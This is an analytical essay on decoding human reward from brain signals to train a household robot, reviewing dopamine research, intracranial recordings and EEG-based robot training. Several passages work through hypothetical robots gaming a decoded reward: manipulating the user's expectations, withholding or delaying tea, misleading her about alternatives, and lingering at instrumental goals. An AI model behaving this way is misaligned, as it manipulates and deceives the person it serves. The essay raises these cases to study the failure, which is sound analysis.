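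Real expectations change, and the robot can get more reward by changing them. Suppose Anna comes home expecting tea, and the robot keeps her talking until she forgets about it. Her expectation slips from 1 to 0 without any disappointment, and the tea then gives an error of 1 instead of 0. The robot also gets more reward by varying the cake than by finding Anna's favorite and staying with it, because a new kind gives its full reward the first time and less with each repetition.

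The robot might even gain reward by depriving Anna of tea. Suppose her expectation moves halfway towards the latest outcome each day. When the robot stops bringing tea, the daily errors are −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, which add up to −2. When it starts again, the errors are the same size but positive and add up to 2, so the robot gains nothing overall. But a neuron can't fire less than zero times a second. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* notes that dips in firing therefore have a narrower range than bursts, and that a proper measurement has to cover the whole length of the dip. If a decoder recorded negative errors at half strength, the totals would be −1 and 2, and the robot would gain 1 each time it withheld tea for weeks and then brought it again.

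### A robot that profits from anticipation

A simpler fault of learned value is that the robot can earn more by making someone wait, without changing their expectations. When the robot stands in front of Anna with the cup, her learned value is 1 at each step while she expects the tea and 0 once she has drunk it. The drink itself adds nothing, so the robot earns 1 if it serves her after one step and 5 if it holds the cup just out of reach for five steps.

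If the tray often led to no tea, its learned value to Anna would eventually fall, so the robot would have to serve her sometimes to keep her expecting tea. That limits the harm, but she would still have a worse afternoon than with a robot that gave her the tea every time.

A decoder might read mostly primary reward with a little learned value mixed in. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a little can be disastrous. Their example has three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0. The *instrumental goal*, a step towards something better, has a reward of −1. The *terminal goal*, which people want for its own sake, has a large reward, M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε. From the instrumental goal, it can stay or move directly to the terminal goal. After the terminal goal,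 it returns to the common state, usually for a long time.

If M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step, which is the best an agent can do. Suppose the agent learns from a reward that is wrong in one place, giving 5 for the instrumental goal instead of −1. By this reward, a full round earns about 1.03 a step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 a step. The agent therefore stays there for good and gets a true reward of −1 a step, the worst possible.

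The theorem covers any faulty reward that mixes true reward with value:

faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Shifting or rescaling the whole thing makes no difference. Value here means the future reward the best policy would collect from a state, relative to its long-run average. If β stays above some fixed positive number, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε guarantee that an agent maximising the faulty reward ends up at −1. In the example with M = 100, a β of slightly over 2 per cent is enough.

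The proof applies only to this three-state example, and it assumes that the agent maximises average reward and that there is a single best policy. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever agents can't revisit the best states often but can easily linger in promising states that give little reward. They say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of this kind, but they give a suggestive example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

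Ratings and choices have this problem as well. The same paper shows that if people compare single steps partly by how promising the next state looks, but the algorithm assumes they are judging reward alone, the learned reward can be the value function plus a constant. An implant that read primary reward separately would therefore have an advantage over asking people, but the example suggests that it might have to separate reward from value very cleanly.

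The theorem does not apply to prediction errors because they contain value twice, with opposite signs. Ng, Harada and Russell used this kind of cancellation in 1999 to add helpful intermediate rewards to a robot's training without changing which policy is best. Marklund and colleagues also describe a warning from Knox and his co-workers, who studied rewards based on an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the best policy's average. When the values are exactly right, the advantage equals the average prediction error the action gives. Using it as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but agents did badly in a set of test environments when Knox's group used learned approximations of it, and a decoder would also give only an approximation.

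### Liking and wanting

*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is pleasure, and most people who heard of the proposal would probably assume that the implant reads it. Wanting is *incentive salience*, a pull towards a reward or anything associated with it. A person can feel this pull towards something she has decided she doesn't want.

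Animals can't describe their pleasure, so researchers count facial reactions. Babies, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge's group injected tiny doses of an opioid-like drug into rats' brains and found that the reactions to sugar doubled or tripled when the drug went into one *hotspot* of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. A second hotspot lies in the back half of the ventral pallidum, one of the main regions that receive signals from the accumbens.

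The same drug has a different effect a millimetre or two away. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that it at least doubled how much rats ate wherever it was delivered in the medial shell, the part of the accumbens that contains the hotspot. At most of these places it didn't affect their facial reactions to sugar, and in one area it reduced them. Electrodes meant to read pleasure could easily end up next to tissue that drives eating without pleasure.

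One recording experiment comes close to what the proposal needs. Berridge and colleagues found that neurons in the pallidum hotspot of rats fired more for sugar than for water three times as salty as the sea. They then depleted the rats of sodium, which made them like the salty water as much as the sugar, and the neurons fired as strongly for the salt as for the sugar. The firing changed with how much the rats liked the salty water, even though the water itself was the same. But the experiment tested only rats and two tastes, so it doesn't show that such a signal would track something as complex as Anna's opinion of her afternoon.

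Dopamine seems to matter for wanting but not for liking. Suppressing it reduces wanting but does not change the facial reactions used to gauge liking. Amphetamine, which boosts dopamine's effects, made rats work harder for sugar when a cue for sugar appeared, but did not change their liking for it. Steven Byrnes's essay *Big picture of phasic dopamine* quotes a finding that animals without dopamine in the forebrain stop looking for food and eventually starve, yet will eat food placed in their mouths. As a human example, Berridge and colleagues cite crack users who search for white granules that they know are not cocaine.

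Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, went further and denied that dopamine mediates reward learning. This seems to conflict with the usual interpretation of the monkey recordings. But the recordings show what the neurons' firing correlates with, while drug and lesion studies show what changes when dopamine is altered, so both sets of results could be correct. Schultz and colleagues thought the signal might both train predictions and influence the choice of actions. Neither side's evidence supports using dopamine as a measure of pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on* (2024), Robinson and Berridge still held that dopamine mediates wanting drugs and other rewards, not liking them.

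Wanting also differs from prediction. When a lever slides out of a cage wall just before food arrives, some rats run to the lever and try to eat it, while others go straight to the food tray. The lever predicts the food equally well for both groups, but only the first group is attracted to the lever itself. A robot that maximised Anna's wanting would have good reason to leave the biscuit tin open on the table, whether or not she enjoyed the biscuits.

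Pleasure looks like a better target, but it is harder to find. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuit that generates it as small and fragile compared with the one for wanting. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* lists larger areas of the human brain whose activity reflects pleasure, including the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Some of this activity may only accompany pleasure or follow from it. That wouldn't matter much for a doctor's rough reading, but a robot that spent years looking for ways to raise the activity might find some that did so without increasing Anna's pleasure.

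### Herd's case for learned value

Learned value did badly as a reward for robots, but it may still be the best place to look for what people want. Herd argues that human preferences may be largely the output of a *critic*, the part of a reinforcement-learning program that estimates future reward and uses the estimate to train the rest. He thinks the amygdala and related areas below the cortex act as the brain's critic. In the strongest version of his theory, the critic also handles abstractions, so when a person says she values freedom, her concept of freedom triggers dopamine release.

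Herd cites brain scans that show activity matching dopamine release when people receive money or social rewards, and monkeys whose dopamine neurons respond when they are about to learn how much water is coming, even though knowing won't get them more. He says that none of these results directly demonstrates the theory and that the human data are much less precise than the animal data. He was interested in building AI systems with a critic that engineers could inspect and edit. Reading a critic inside a living person is a different task, but if he is right about people, their preferences are in that critic.

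A commenter on the essay objected that heroin would strongly excite the reward system of someone who has no wish to take it. Reinforcement-learning programs often pair the critic with an *actor*, which chooses what to do. The commenter argued that a lifetime of experience has trained the actor to refuse heroin. If researchers could isolate a person's reward circuitry, they would still lack information needed to learn that person's values.

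Herd replied that the critic could also be the cause of the refusal. When a person imagines stealing to pay for the next dose, the critic gives that prospect a very low value, which outweighs the drug's appeal. He agreed that the actor controls much of our behaviour but said that the critic trained the actor. He also accepted that a decision can come from a complicated interaction between the actor, the critic and the person's model of the world.

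This is a good defence of the theory, but it creates a problem for the implant. If Herd is right, the critic gives heroin a high value when someone imagines the euphoria and a low value when she imagines the withdrawal. To learn her preference, a robot would have to know which thought the reading went with, but under the proposal it receives only a number.

Another reader doubted that a critic that can attach value to any idea could work, since a brain could then reward itself just by imagining things. Herd answered that the critic learns to tell imagination from reality, because someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat is hungry by evening. The reader also warned about groups, such as cults, whose members keep rewarding one another with approval. If Herd is right that approval can become valuable in this way, a decoder would assign high reward to a cult meeting that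 its members enjoyed.

### One reward function or several

A person may not have a single reward function to decode. There is some evidence that the brain puts different goods on a common scale. Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006) reviewed brain-imaging studies and identified a consistent set of responses to rewards ranging from squirts of juice to cultural artefacts. Someone choosing between tea and a walk must also compare them somehow. But making that comparison once doesn't require a fixed rule that assigns each option a number.

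Schultz and colleagues doubted that a single number was enough even for learning. An animal with only one signal for how good things are might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They suggested that other brain structures track what kind of reward arrived, while dopamine neurons send the simple teaching signal. The broadcast to the robots would leave out the kind of reward.

Different parts of the brain may also learn from different signals. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes proposes that some brain circuits learn from familiar rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, others from narrower rewards suited to one subsystem, and others from direct corrections, for instance about when to flinch. He has since noted that the essay contains important errors, although he still believes much of the general picture, so his proposal is best treated as a hypothesis. There is much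 firmer evidence that wanting and liking are distinct. Berridge and colleagues also separate incentive salience from considered desires, which depend more on the cortex, and the two can conflict in addiction.

A brain signal's meaning can change with the surroundings. In some parts of the nucleus accumbens, the same kind of interference makes a rat show desire in a comfortable home environment and fear under bright lights and loud rock music. A decoder calibrated in a quiet clinic might therefore misread the same person at a party.

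Anna's recent past also matters. Herd notes that the dopamine response scales with what an animal has lately received. Four food pellets produce a large response if four is the most it has had, but only about four tenths as much if it has recently had ten. He concludes that people aren't maximising any single quantity, because how much something is worth to them depends on the path they took to it. A reward function could still work if Anna's history were part of the state, so that tea after a week of champagne counted as a different event from tea after a week of water, but a robot could then improve its score by keeping her treats small for a while so that later ones produce a larger response.

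If the builders add several signals together, the robot's behaviour depends on the weight they give each one. Suppose Anna's response to a biscuit is 0.2 for pleasure and 0.9 for wanting, while her considered judgement, if an implant could read it, is −0.8. If each signal has a weight of 1, the total is 0.3 and the robot brings her the biscuit. If the builders give wanting a weight of zero, the total is −0.6 and the robot doesn't bring it.

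## What electrodes can record of human reward

Most of the single-neuron evidence in the last section came from monkeys and rats. Researchers can seldom record inside a human brain, and when they do, the patient usually needs surgery anyway and agrees to play a game for the study. Some of these patients have Parkinson's disease or a severe tremor and are having deep brain stimulation, in which a surgeon lowers a wire far into the brain to deliver current. A research electrode can go down the same track first. Other patients have epilepsy that drugs don't control, and have electrodes in their brains for days while doctors look for the source of their seizures.

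The literature is small. *Emerging insights in human brain and behavior from intracranial recordings*, a review of the field, selected fifteen studies published between 2009 and 2024. It doesn't claim to be exhaustive, but it notes that recordings from deep structures and recordings over long periods, both of which the proposal needs, are particularly scarce.

### Neurons that respond to unexpected coins

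In *Human Substantia Nigra Neurons Encode Unexpected Financial Rewards* (2009), Zaghloul and colleagues came close to repeating the monkey experiment in people. During surgery, ten patients with Parkinson's drew cards from a red deck and a blue deck on a screen. One deck won 65 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent, and the patients had to work out which was better. They saw gold coins and heard a cash register when they won, and saw a blank screen and heard a buzz when they lost, but they received no real money. Each patient drew about 90 cards in five minutes, and by the end they were choosing the better deck 70 per cent of the time.

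The electrodes picked up 67 distinguishable cells in the substantia nigra, and the researchers kept the 15 that looked like dopamine neurons. They then estimated what each patient expected from each deck, giving the most weight to recent draws, and sorted the results into expected and unexpected. Between 150 and 375 milliseconds after the result appeared, 14 of the 15 cells fired more for unexpected wins than for unexpected losses. Expected wins and expected losses produced no reliable difference, which is consistent with the cells signaling prediction errors.

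This is good evidence that the animal findings apply to people, but an electrode in the substantia nigra might detect that something had gone better than expected without measuring how much better. Firing tended to rise with the size of the error, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, and most of the difference came from extra firing after wins. The figure of 14 out of 15 also makes the method look more reliable than it is, because the cells were selected partly for their response to feedback. In animals, this structure also contains a separate group of neurons that inhibit other brain areas, according to another study, *Electrophysiological evidence for functionally distinct neuronal populations in the human substantia nigra*. An electrode slightly out of place could record those instead.

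### Measuring dopamine itself

A neuron's firing shows that it is active, but not how much dopamine reaches the cells it connects to. Researchers measure dopamine with fast-scan cyclic voltammetry. *Aseptic, semi-sealed cranial chamber implants*, which describes long-term recording in monkeys, explains the procedure. The equipment sweeps the voltage on a thin carbon fibre from −0.4 to 1.3 volts. Dopamine molecules at the tip lose and regain electrons at known points in the sweep, which produces a small current. Acidity and movement also change the current, so a statistical model has to estimate the part due to dopamine before anyone can try to decode reward from that estimate.

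*Sub-Second Dopamine Detection in Human Striatum* (Kishida, Sandberg and colleagues, 2011) showed that the method could work in one patient during brain surgery. Five years later, Kishida's group used it with 17 Parkinson's patients who placed bets and won or lost money. According to *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, dopamine in the striatum followed a mixture of the prediction error and a counterfactual error, which is how much better or worse the result could have been. Decades of animal work had suggested that it would follow the prediction error alone.

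Suppose Anna stakes £20 of her £100 on a share that rises by 10 per cent. She expected to win nothing and wins £2, so her prediction error is +2. If she had staked all £100, she would have won £10, which is £8 more, so her error relative to that outcome is −8. If the two errors simply add together, the signal is 2 − 8 = −6, even though she made money. How the brain actually combines them is unknown. A robot that learned from this signal would lose reward for serving Anna a good cup of tea if she could see a better one on the next table. It could also gain reward by serving her mediocre tea and telling her that the alternatives were much worse.

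The patients' illness may have affected the result, since Parkinson's destroys dopamine neurons. *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors* (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) instead reports on three people with essential tremor, which researchers think leaves the dopamine system intact. These patients chose between options that paid $1 or nothing, and later also between options that cost them $1 or nothing, and they kept their winnings. An electrode in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, measured dopamine ten times a second.

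Across all the trials, dopamine levels didn't differ between outcomes that were better than expected and those that were worse. When the researchers looked only at trials with something to win, the levels differed within 300 milliseconds. On trials with something to lose, they found no difference until they changed their model of how the patients learned. The new model assumes that a person keeps separate expectations for rewards and punishments. It fitted the choices of both the patients and 42 healthy volunteers who played the same game better than the usual model did. Under the new model, dopamine levels did reflect errors in predicting punishment, but later, between 400 and 600 milliseconds after the event.

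Dopamine neurons in the monkeys had mostly ignored unpleasant events, so this result is encouraging for using a single sensor to detect both Anna's response to her tea and the nurse's annoyance at the kettle. But the study had only three patients, and losing a dollar is not much like being woken up. Kishida, whose laboratory ran the study, said in Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Research Shows Human Behavior Guided by Fast Changes in Dopamine Levels* (2023) that little work had directly examined what dopamine does on fast timescales in the human brain.

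The signal is also weak from one event to the next. The published statistics allow a rough estimate. On the reward trials, the new model gave 438 positive and 252 negative errors, and at 200 milliseconds the t-statistic for the difference between them was 2.1. That corresponds to a gap between the averages of

2.1 × √(1/438 + 1/252) ≈ 0.17 standard deviations

If the readings follow a bell curve, the best cut-off at that moment labels a single event correctly about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For punishments, the figure at 500 milliseconds is about 54 per cent. To judge with 90 per cent accuracy whether Anna's tea was better or worse than expected, a robot would have to average the readings from about 240 cups. The 70 per cent decoder assumed earlier yielded about 210 bits in half an hour, while the 53 per cent one would yield fewer than 6.

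A decoder can do better by using the whole trace instead of one moment. Sands and colleagues trained classifiers this way that could distinguish positive from negative errors for both rewards and punishments under the new model. A better sensor that stayed in place for years might also improve on these figures. But statistically significant group averages can come from readings that contain almost no information about a person's response to a single cup of tea.

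Researchers can also measure serotonin, another chemical messenger, this way. In *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra* (2024), patients with Parkinson's accepted or rejected fair and unfair offers of money from human and computer players. Dopamine followed the change in value from one offer to the next, much as a prediction error would, while serotonin followed the value of the current offer. If that holds outside the experiment, serotonin could be the better target for builders who want to know how good the present moment is rather than how surprising it is. Overall dopamine was also higher when patients rejected more offers, which they did when playing against people, so the decoder would have to account for who Anna was with.

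### Value signals in the cortex

Researchers can record from epilepsy patients for longer and with more electrodes, though mostly in other parts of the brain. *Encoding of Multiple Reward-Related Computations in Transient and Sustained High-Frequency Activity* (Saez, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from 192 electrodes on the orbitofrontal cortex of ten patients. In a session of 15 to 20 minutes, each patient chose repeatedly between a sure prize and a gamble with stated odds. The researchers measured fast electrical activity, between 70 and 200 cycles a second, and examined which features of the game it followed.

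The recorded activity followed nearly all of these features, including the risk of the gamble, the chance of winning, the value of the chosen option, wins, losses, prediction errors and regret, meaning the extra money that the other option would have paid. On average, about a fifth of the electrodes responded to any given feature, and the features weren't neatly separated into different areas. Some electrodes also carried information about the previous round for more than a second, although that round had no detectable influence on what patients chose next. A decoder trained to find "reward" in this activity could easily pick up risk or regret as well, since all of these change when a gamble pays off.

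Lopez-Persem, Bastin and colleagues (2020), in *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system*, came closest to recording what people say they like. They recorded from 4,273 sites in 36 patients, who rated how much they liked pictures of food and, in a longer version of the task, faces and paintings. Fast activity rose with the rating in 18 of the 77 brain regions they analysed, including parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. The signal was strongest about 0.5 to 1 second after the picture appeared.

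Two of the four properties in the title would help the proposal. The signal appeared for different kinds of object, so a decoder might not need a new scale for each. It also appeared while patients were busy guessing the age of a face or a painting, so Anna wouldn't have to stop and think about whether she liked her tea.

The other two cause trouble. Activity before the picture appeared already predicted the rating, and earlier brain-scanning studies had linked such baseline activity to mood and background music. A robot that happened to come in during Anna's favourite song would get some of the credit for the song. The signal also reflected confidence, which is highest when people strongly like or strongly dislike something. With v standing for how much she likes a thing, from −1 to 1, suppose the reading is

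reading = v + v²

Something Anna loves gives 2, and something she feels indifferent about gives 0. Something she detests also gives 0 (−1 + 1), so the robot can't distinguish her disgust from indifference. The equal weights are invented, but any squared term makes strong dislike look milder than it is.

These patients rated pictures and didn't eat the food, so the recordings are better evidence of the value people expect from a thing than of the pleasure they get from it. In *Multi-areal neural dynamics encode human decision making*, Overton, Moxon and colleagues came closer to a working decoder by reading patients' choices, trial by trial, from fast activity across several brain regions. But a robot could have learned those choices by watching what the patients did.

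### Where the labels come from

In all of these experiments, the researchers needed a label for each event before they could look for a matching signal, which is the grounding problem from the tea example. Saez and colleagues calculated most of their labels from the sums of money on the screen, assuming that a dollar's effect on the patient followed its face value. Lopez-Persem and colleagues asked patients for ratings and checked that the ratings predicted which of two items each patient later chose.

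Prediction errors are harder to label, because nobody can observe what a patient expected. Zaghloul and Sands inferred it from the patient's choices with a mathematical model of learning, so the labels depend on the model. When Sands and colleagues labelled the punishment trials with the standard model, their classifier did no better than chance, but it succeeded on the same dopamine traces when they used the new model. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to inferring wants from behaviour applies here too, because the builders must assume something about how Anna chooses before they can calibrate the decoder.

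More calibration reduces random errors in the labels but not consistent ones. Averaging over 100 similar events cuts a random error of 0.3 in Anna's ratings to about 0.03, but if politeness adds 0.2 to every rating of the robot's tea, the average stays 0.2 too high. Testing the decoder against more of her ratings won't reveal this bias, because a decoder that predicted her polite ratings exactly would get a perfect score.

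In an online exchange about brain–computer interfaces and alignment, one reader suggested that an implant could score a reaction on several scales at once, for example 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for cringing, 1 for disgust, 7 for amusement and 2 for excitement. He argued that people can't easily report fifteen such feelings separately, but that the brain must contain them. The essay's author asked whether grounding the readings would mean calibrating a person's cringe signal, then her disgust, then her amusement, matching each to stimuli and to her own reports. The reader thought so, which means the work would grow with each feeling added. He said different reactions should in principle involve different small groups of cells deep in the brain, but he wasn't sure whether this would hold in practice.

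His suggestion is attractive because it would keep information that a single number loses. A robot could learn that Anna laughed at its joke and also found it revolting. But if people can't introspect along fifteen scales, they can't supply labels for them. The builders would have to rely instead on stimuli they assume are disgusting or funny, and many events are both. To tell the two signals apart, they would need many stimuli, chosen for Anna, that are only disgusting and many that are only funny. The reader also pointed out that several of the likely sources, such as the insula and the amygdala, are rather deep in the brain, and wondered whether skin conductance and fleeting facial expressions might work better.

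### Another day, another person

A decoder used at home would have to keep working from month to month, and its builders would like to reuse it for other customers. The recordings provide little evidence about whether either is possible.

| Recording | Patients | What it captured | How clear it was | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaghloul and colleagues | 10 with Parkinson's | Prediction error, mostly for gains | 14 of 15 selected cells | 5 minutes |
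| *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations* | 17 with Parkinson's | Prediction error mixed with what might have been | No plain prediction error | One betting game |
| Sands and colleagues | 3 with essential tremor | Separate errors for reward and punishment | Roughly 53 to 54 per cent per event at one moment, by the estimate above | Part of one operation |
| Saez and colleagues | 10 with epilepsy | Risk, value, prediction error, regret | About a fifth of electrodes for each feature | 15 to 20 minutes |
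| Lopez-Persem and colleagues | 36 with epilepsy | Expected liking, and confidence | 18 of 77 regions | Electrodes in place for up to two weeks |

Together these experiments tested 76 people. In Sands's experiment, the surgical team removed the research electrode before finishing the operation, so nobody could test the same decoder on the same patient the next day. Saez and colleagues tested each patient in one session. Lopez-Persem's patients kept their electrodes long enough for a test on a later day, but that experiment aimed to find where value signals occur, and its brain-wide search pooled recording sites from different patients.

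A decoder fitted to one person may not work for another. Doctors placed the epilepsy electrodes wherever each patient's treatment required, so no two patients had the same set. Saez and colleagues found each of their signals in at least six of the ten patients. The other patients may have had the signal somewhere the electrodes missed. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* suggests, based on animal research, that a value signal can vary from one tiny site to the next even where the average over an area looks orderly. A decoder fitted to Anna's electrodes would be reading her particular sites, so the nurse would need her own calibration.

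The same study checked each electrode's recordings for the dependence on recent rewards that Herd described in animals. Such dependence would also make a decoder less reliable from day to day.

### From the hospital to the household

The research recordings added little to the patients' risk. Sands and colleagues say that nobody has linked this kind of research to any change in the outcome or risks of the operation. But their patients had already accepted those risks to treat a tremor. Anna has no tremor, so if she wanted a reward sensor in her caudate nucleus, she would take on the whole risk of deep brain surgery to get better tea. Sands and colleagues describe their method as severely constrained by its dependence on operations that patients already need, and they say that extending the findings to healthy people is a significant challenge.

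Depth makes this worse because a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface can't reach the midbrain or the striatum, where researchers have measured prediction errors most directly. The orbitofrontal cortex is on the surface, though on the underside of the frontal lobe, and is easier to reach without damaging tissue. Signals recorded there contain the mixture of risk, value and regret that Saez and colleagues found.

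The body can also eventually reject a permanent sensor, and a wire that shifts slightly may end up among different cells. The decoder would then need fresh labels from Anna, perhaps many times over the life of the implant. *Aseptic, semi-sealed cranial chamber implants* reports long-term dopamine recordings from monkeys that had a chamber fixed to the skull and did a simple eye-movement task for rewards. Each dopamine reading also requires the device to apply a voltage to the fibre, so the sensor uses power for measurement as well as for the radio. An implant can't use much power, because the heat it gives off warms the brain.

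An implant could send reward signals over a low-energy Bluetooth link if it summarised its recordings first. In 2021 the company Neuralink showed a macaque playing a video game through an implant with 1,024 electrodes and a Bluetooth link. If each electrode took 20,000 samples a second at 10 bits each, the raw stream would be about 205 million bits a second, roughly a hundred times what low-energy Bluetooth can carry. Summaries are much smaller. Ten dopamine readings a second at 16 bits each come to 160 bits a second, and the strength of the fast activity at 192 electrodes, sent 20 times a second at the same precision, comes to about 61,000. The implant could calculate these summaries itself and discard the raw data, but if researchers later discovered that they had summarised the wrong feature, they couldn't decode the earlier sessions again.

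### Sensors that need no surgery

Scalp electrodes can't replace the cortical recordings described here. Saez and colleagues explain that the fast activity, which carried most of the value information, is too weak by the time it reaches the scalp, and that the orbitofrontal cortex is too far away. Slower rhythms reach the scalp better, but when Lopez-Persem and colleagues predicted ratings from all the frequency bands together, the fast bands contributed about ten times as much as the slow ones, which carried no information that the fast ones lacked. Those recordings came from electrodes inside the brain, and the scalp would blur the slow rhythms further. EEG can pick up broad responses shared by large areas of cortex, including the error-related potential, a brief voltage change after a person notices a mistake.

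Functional MRI has found responses in the striatum that look like prediction errors, but it is slow and doesn't show which chemical messenger is responsible. Air in the sinuses also degrades its images of the orbitofrontal cortex. Optical headsets are far more convenient than a scanner, and Anna could wear one on the sofa. But their light reaches only the outer part of the brain, so they can't measure the striatum. They might help to estimate how alert or engaged she is, but that wouldn't show whether she liked the tea.

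Researchers may be able to use brain science without fitting a sensor to every user. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists a proposal to infer the brain's reward functions by combining neural-network models, inverse reinforcement learning and comparisons based on evolution. It also lists training AI systems on brain data, and describes many of its ideas as embryonic. Such work would fit the design in which researchers record from some volunteers and then train a model, and it could use existing hospital recordings.

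In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) measured rapid changes in dopamine in healthy people, in the nasal tissue that detects smells. The participants learned to expect a drink in one task and money in another. As they learned, the peak in dopamine moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it, as it had in the monkeys with the light and the juice. When the researchers changed the amount or timing of the money without warning, the pattern quickly adjusted.

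If other groups can repeat this result, it would remove one of the largest objections to the proposal, because tracking Anna's prediction errors would not require opening her skull. However, the paper is a preprint, and a signal in the nose that behaves like a prediction error may not be the one that drives learning in the striatum. The two signals could differ when Anna has a cold, or when the tea smells better than it tastes.

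## Machines that have been trained on brain signals

A decoder that is right about a single cup of tea only 53 per cent of the time could still train a robot, because a learning algorithm can average over many cups. Several groups have tried training machines on brain signals, mostly recorded from outside the skull, and some of their robots learned faster as a result. But most of the robots were simulated, and in the best-known recent experiment the people whose brain signals trained the robot had never seen it.

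### The training loop

A person watches the robot act, and the decoder's estimate of approval or error becomes the robot's reward. If Anna's robot carries a full teapot over her laptop and she winces, the decoder detects a probable error and the robot receives a negative reward. After many repetitions, the robot learns to go around the desk.

Most of this research uses the error-related potential. People produce it involuntarily, so Anna wouldn't have to press anything. However, it only registers that something has gone wrong. A robot that stood in the corner all day would seldom provoke one, so a robot that only tried to avoid error signals would have no reason to make tea. Researchers therefore usually keep a *task reward*, a hand-written reward for finishing the job, and add the brain signal to it:

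total reward = task reward + α × brain reward

An engineer also has to choose the weight α (alpha). If it is very small, the brain signal makes no difference. If it is very large, the robot may learn to avoid upsetting anyone by doing very little.

The reading also arrives after the action that caused it. Working out which earlier action deserves the reward or blame is called *credit assignment*. The error-related potential appears on the scalp in well under a second, but the changes in blood flow that optical headsets measure take several seconds. If the robot takes ten actions a second, a reading delayed by five seconds arrives 50 actions late. By then the robot has put the teapot down safely and is handing Anna a cup, so a simple algorithm would penalise that action instead.

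Experimenters usually avoid this problem by cutting the recording into windows that start at a known event, such as the moment the robot shows its choice. At home, a program would first have to work out what Anna was reacting to, which might be something unrelated to the robot, such as an email.

### How much noise a learner can tolerate

Suppose that each action is either good or bad for Anna, worth +1 or −1, and that the decoder gets the sign wrong with probability e. If an action's true average reward is m, the average reading is

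(1 − e) × m + e × (−m) = (1 − 2e) × m

With e at 0.3, every average shrinks to 40 per cent of its true size. But the ranking of the actions stays the same as long as e is below one half, so a robot that averages over enough trials makes the same choice as it would with a perfect decoder. The number of trials it needs to tell two actions apart grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with a perfect decoder, that is about 6 times as many trials for a decoder that is right 70 per cent of the time and about 280 times as many for one that is right 53 per cent of the time.

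This argument assumes that the decoder makes mistakes equally often after every action. Suppose instead that the robot can bring Anna tea, which is good 70 per cent of the time, or show her an old photograph, which is good 60 per cent of the time. Drinking moves her jaw and disturbs the scalp recording, so the decoder misreads 30 per cent of her reactions to tea. She sits still for the photograph, and the decoder misreads only 5 per cent. The shares of positive readings are

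tea: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

photograph: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

The robot therefore shows her photographs, although the tea is better for her. More data only makes it more likely to choose wrongly. Engineers could correct the readings if they knew both error rates. For the tea, (0.58 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.6) recovers the true 0.7. But to measure the error rate for tea, they would need to know what Anna really thought of each cup, which they built the decoder to find out.

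### Error signals from the scalp

In 2017, a team from MIT and Boston University used error-related potentials to correct a humanoid robot called Baxter while a person watched it sort objects. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Baxter indicated which of two choices it was about to make, and scalp electrodes picked up whether the person noticed a mistake. The software classified the signal in 10 to 30 milliseconds. Earlier systems had required people to think in a prescribed way or look at particular flashing lights, but this one only required them to mentally agree or disagree.

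The team also found a second reaction, which occurs when the system misses the first one. The software couldn't yet recognise this reaction in real time, but one of the researchers expected accuracy above 90 per cent once it could.

These people were reacting live to a physical robot, unlike those in most later experiments. But the signal corrected the robot's current choice and didn't train it for the next one. The task also suited an error signal unusually well because there were only two options, so learning that one was wrong identified the right one. A robot deciding what to do for Anna on a wet afternoon has many options, and an error signal rules out only the one it tried.

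Kim and colleagues used error signals from the brain to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and put it at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The brain data came from a public dataset, recorded earlier from 12 people who each wore 32 scalp electrodes while watching a robot do things they didn't expect.

The decoder, a small neural network called EEGNet, took two seconds of recording and estimated the probability p that the person had seen an error. The brain reward was 1 − p, which the researchers combined with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. For each person, they used a decoder trained only on the other eleven. Its accuracy was usually 70 to 90 per cent, though for some people it was little better than chance. This suggests that a scalp decoder can work on a new person without first being calibrated on them,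 which is encouraging for the proposal.

The researchers compared the result with two hand-written rewards. The *sparse* reward covered only success and collisions. The *dense* reward also credited the arm for staying close to an ideal path. They trained each arm for 150,000 steps and repeated the training five times for each person and reward.

| Stage of training | Success with sparse reward | Success with brain signal added | Success with dense reward |
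|---|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 steps | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Next 50,000 steps | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| Last 50,000 steps | 0% | 39% | 54% |

Training with the brain signal clearly worked better than training with the sparse reward. The paper calls the brain signal's performance comparable to that of the dense reward. This is generous for a gap of 15 percentage points, although results varied so much between runs that the true gap is uncertain.

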